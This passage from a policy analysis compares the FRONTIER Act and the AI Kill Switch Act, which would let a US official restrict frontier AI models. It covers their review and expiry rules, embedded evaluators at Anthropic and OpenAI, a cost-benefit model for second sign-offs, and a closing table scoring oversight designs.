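If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, apparently no court can review it except on constitutional grounds. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could lapse before any judge had the power to examine it. The secretary would not have to publish such an order either.

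The AI Kill Switch Act lets a developer challenge an order in an appeals court immediately, but the order lasts until the secretary or a court ends it. The bill also requires an audit of whether the company obeyed, but not of whether the secretary was right to act.

The FRONTIER Act would be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop an administration from using another law to avoid the safeguards. But an official could still cite a different danger. The June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might get the models, which a court might not consider an imminent catastrophic risk.

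Neither bill gives Congress a special way to overrule an order. In 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. An override therefore has to pass both houses, and the president can veto it. Congress could instead make long restrictions lapse unless it voted to extend them. That would be a stronger check on the secretary, but a dangerous model could return if Congress failed to act.

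The FRONTIER Act also depends on an office that does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would also handle incident reports and license outside assessors. By comparison, CISA had not finished its one rule on reporting cyberattacks after more than four and a half years. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold that decides which models the law covers but not lower it, so the emergency power would not reach a dangerous model trained with less computation than the threshold.

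The FRONTIER Act uses both patrols and alarms. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor, who would report to the under secretary at least every six months. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The public could also report incidents in confidence. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations of the law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, objects more narrowly that employees could use the confidential channel to report incidents but would have no protection from being fired for it. That weakens the alarm, since employees may be the only people who know about a danger inside a company.

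The bill would also remove some existing checks. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's limits on state law target measures such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue developers under the federal law.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The FRONTIER Act was still pending in committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee vote that month and, after the OpenAI breach, new rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*,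 2026).

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to start again.

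### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can also inspect a company without having to approve anything. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would get access similar to its own employees'. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because METR lacks the examiners' legal powers and cannot order Anthropic to change anything. METR can, however, tell the public what it finds, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

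How useful a later check is depends heavily on what counts as a narrow redaction. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers had to trust METR for much of its conclusion.

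OpenAI announced its own terms in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope may matter more than the redactions, because a company that helps choose the questions can keep an evaluator away from a problem, as OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face inquiry showed.

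Both companies entered into these arrangements voluntarily, and the arrangements don't speed up any government decision. They could make it safer to let one official act alone, because that official would have a source of information besides the developer. In an emergency, the evaluators would need permission to warn the government immediately, without waiting for the company to review a report.

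### Harm that a later review cannot undo

A court can reverse an order, but it cannot bring back the dead or recall a model that thousands of people have copied. This is the main objection to acting first and reviewing later, and it is decisive for some choices. Suppose the first official is wrong with probability q, and a second reviewer would catch a share c of those mistakes in advance. An uncorrected mistake costs L before later review can end it, including any permanent harm, and waiting for the second reviewer costs W. The second sign-off is worth having if

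q × c × L > W

If the official is wrong 10 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 70 percent of the mistakes, waiting for the review is worthwhile only if a mistake does at least about 14 times as much harm as the wait.

If a week of public use of a model counts as one unit, mistakenly taking a model offline for six weeks loses six units. When the model runs on the developer's own computers, a second sign-off saves 0.42 units on average, which is too little to justify leaving a possibly dangerous model online for a month. But wrongly publishing the weights of a dangerous model might do 1,000 units of harm. A second sign-off would then save 70 units on average, far more than the four units lost by waiting four weeks.

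It is therefore reasonable to let one official withdraw a hosted model, pause a training run or demand records, if review follows quickly. Even these orders can do lasting damage, since a small developer might run out of money within 45 days. Requiring agreement beforehand makes more sense for publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, giving those weights to another organisation, or shipping advanced chips to a buyer who might pass them on. Agreement from one extra reviewer with independent evidence may be enough.

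An expiry date can also let a developer do something irreversible. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order can be issued only while a provisional order is in effect, and the secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If an overworked department missed a renewal deadline, it could not restore the restriction until the facts had materially changed, and by then the developer might have published the weights. The bill could prevent this by keeping a ban on publishing weights in place until a court or a second official agreed to lift it.

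The table scores each design from 0 (hardly or not at all) to 2 (fully). The scores are rough judgements, and only the ship rules, chemical tests, one-stop shop and June letter have much of a track record. Totals would mean little because a design can score well on review and still give nobody the power to act.

| Design | Sign-offs removed | Reasons given | Outside review | Means of correction |
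|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance of ship safety rules | 2: silence counts as consent | 1: objections are in writing, but silence needs no explanation | 1: other governments can object | 1: a government can opt out |
| Mutual recognition of chemical tests | 1: repeat tests disappear, but national approvals remain | 2: regulators receive the test data | 2: inspectors check the laboratories | 2: each government still makes its own decision |
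| EU one-stop shop | 1: one lead investigates, but others can object | 2: written decisions | 2: other regulators and the courts | 1: effective but slow |
| FRONTIER Act order | 2: one secretary decides | 1: the public sees final orders only | 1: courts must wait for a final order | 2: expiry, a hearing and a duty to lift the order |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | 2: one secretary decides | 1: a report to Congress | 2: an appeals court from the first day | 1: appeal, but no expiry |
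| METR staff at Anthropic | 0: no approval disappears | 1: published findings, with redactions | 2: broad access | 0: no power to change a decision |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | 0: no approval disappears | 1: published findings, with redactions and possible delays | 1: an agreed scope | 0: no power to change a decision |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | 2: one secretary decided | 0: no details of the concern | 0: very limited access to the courts | 1: the department could withdraw it |
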